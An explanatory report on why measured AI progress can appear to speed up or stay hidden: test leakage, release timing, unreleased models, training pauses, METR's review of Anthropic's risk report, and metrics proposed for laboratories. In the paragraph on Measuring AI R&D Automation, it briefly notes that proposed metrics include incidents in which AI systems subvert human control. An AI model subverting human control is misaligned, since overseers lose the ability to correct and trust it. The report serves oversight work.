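Even when models improve steadily, the S-shaped curve of a benchmark's scores or a change in the test software can look like an acceleration. Scores also rise when test questions leak into the training data. Suppose a model can solve half of a 100-question test, but its training data included 20 of the questions with their answers. If it remembers those 20 answers and solves half of the other 80 questions, it scores 60 instead of 50.

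A single leak of test questions into training data looks like a one-time jump in scores, but leakage can look like an acceleration if each new model was trained on more of the test than the last. Private questions and questions written after the model was trained are a good check. Removing public questions is a weaker check, because losing even a few tasks can change an estimate a lot, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

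More frequent releases can also make progress look faster, even if research has not sped up. If a company starts releasing each model three months earlier, the public record rises by 3.75 points at the normal rate of 15 a year, almost enough to pass the 4-point threshold. Epoch AI checked for a related problem by drawing straight lines between record scores and comparing the curves on daily values, so that periods with many releases did not count for more. Its broad conclusions stayed the same.

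### Misses

An acceleration can also stay hidden if a company doesn't release its best models. The Indian Express reports that the newer models behind METR's estimate finished training between July and October 2026 and that Anthropic had released none of them. A three-month release delay hides 3.75 points at the old rate and 7.5 points if that rate has doubled.

Public data can still contain part of the signal. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with only public models and some other selections of the data. A jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the scores well. With so few models, though, a jump without faster growth afterward is hard to rule out.

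Even the company developing the models may be late to recognize an acceleration. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

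Pauses in training could hide an acceleration. If a company doubles its rate of improvement from 15 to 30 points a year but stops training for six months, it gains 15 points that year, just as the old trend predicts. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in September for companies to slow the pace of improvement, so this problem could soon matter. Researchers would need to know how long training ran to calculate progress per month of training.

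Economic data would not show a short acceleration in AI progress because companies need time to adopt a new model and reorganize around it. Productivity figures for 2026 therefore mostly reflect older systems.

### Data that only the laboratories hold

Outsiders can count released models, published code and some spending, but they can't see most of what they would need to separate AI feedback from other causes. METR's list of the data it used at Anthropic, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, includes scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in different kinds of training, past efficiency gains, staff numbers, records of who contributed what, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also withheld from METR some relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

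METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for this access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check under those conditions. METR does not accept payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder for others to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

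*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that laboratories track how many experiments AI agents run, how long those experiments last, how often the agents fail, and what kinds of problems people give them. It also recommends standards that would let companies share results without revealing private information. Companies could report these figures regularly, but most of them measure activity, so they would be more informative alongside a measure of how much the experiments improved the next model.

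*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. That share should rise as AI replaces human research, but it would also rise if a company simply bought more chips. Tracking how researchers spend their time, another of the proposed metrics, could help tell these cases apart. The metrics also include incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

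In November 2026, OpenAI published a series showing how the perplexity of its models has changed in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and asked other companies to do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity takes longer to reach its limit than a benchmark score does, but companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same text and split it into pieces the same way. Pretraining perplexity also leaves out gains from later training, such as reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration of 2024, pretraining perplexity would not have shown most of it.
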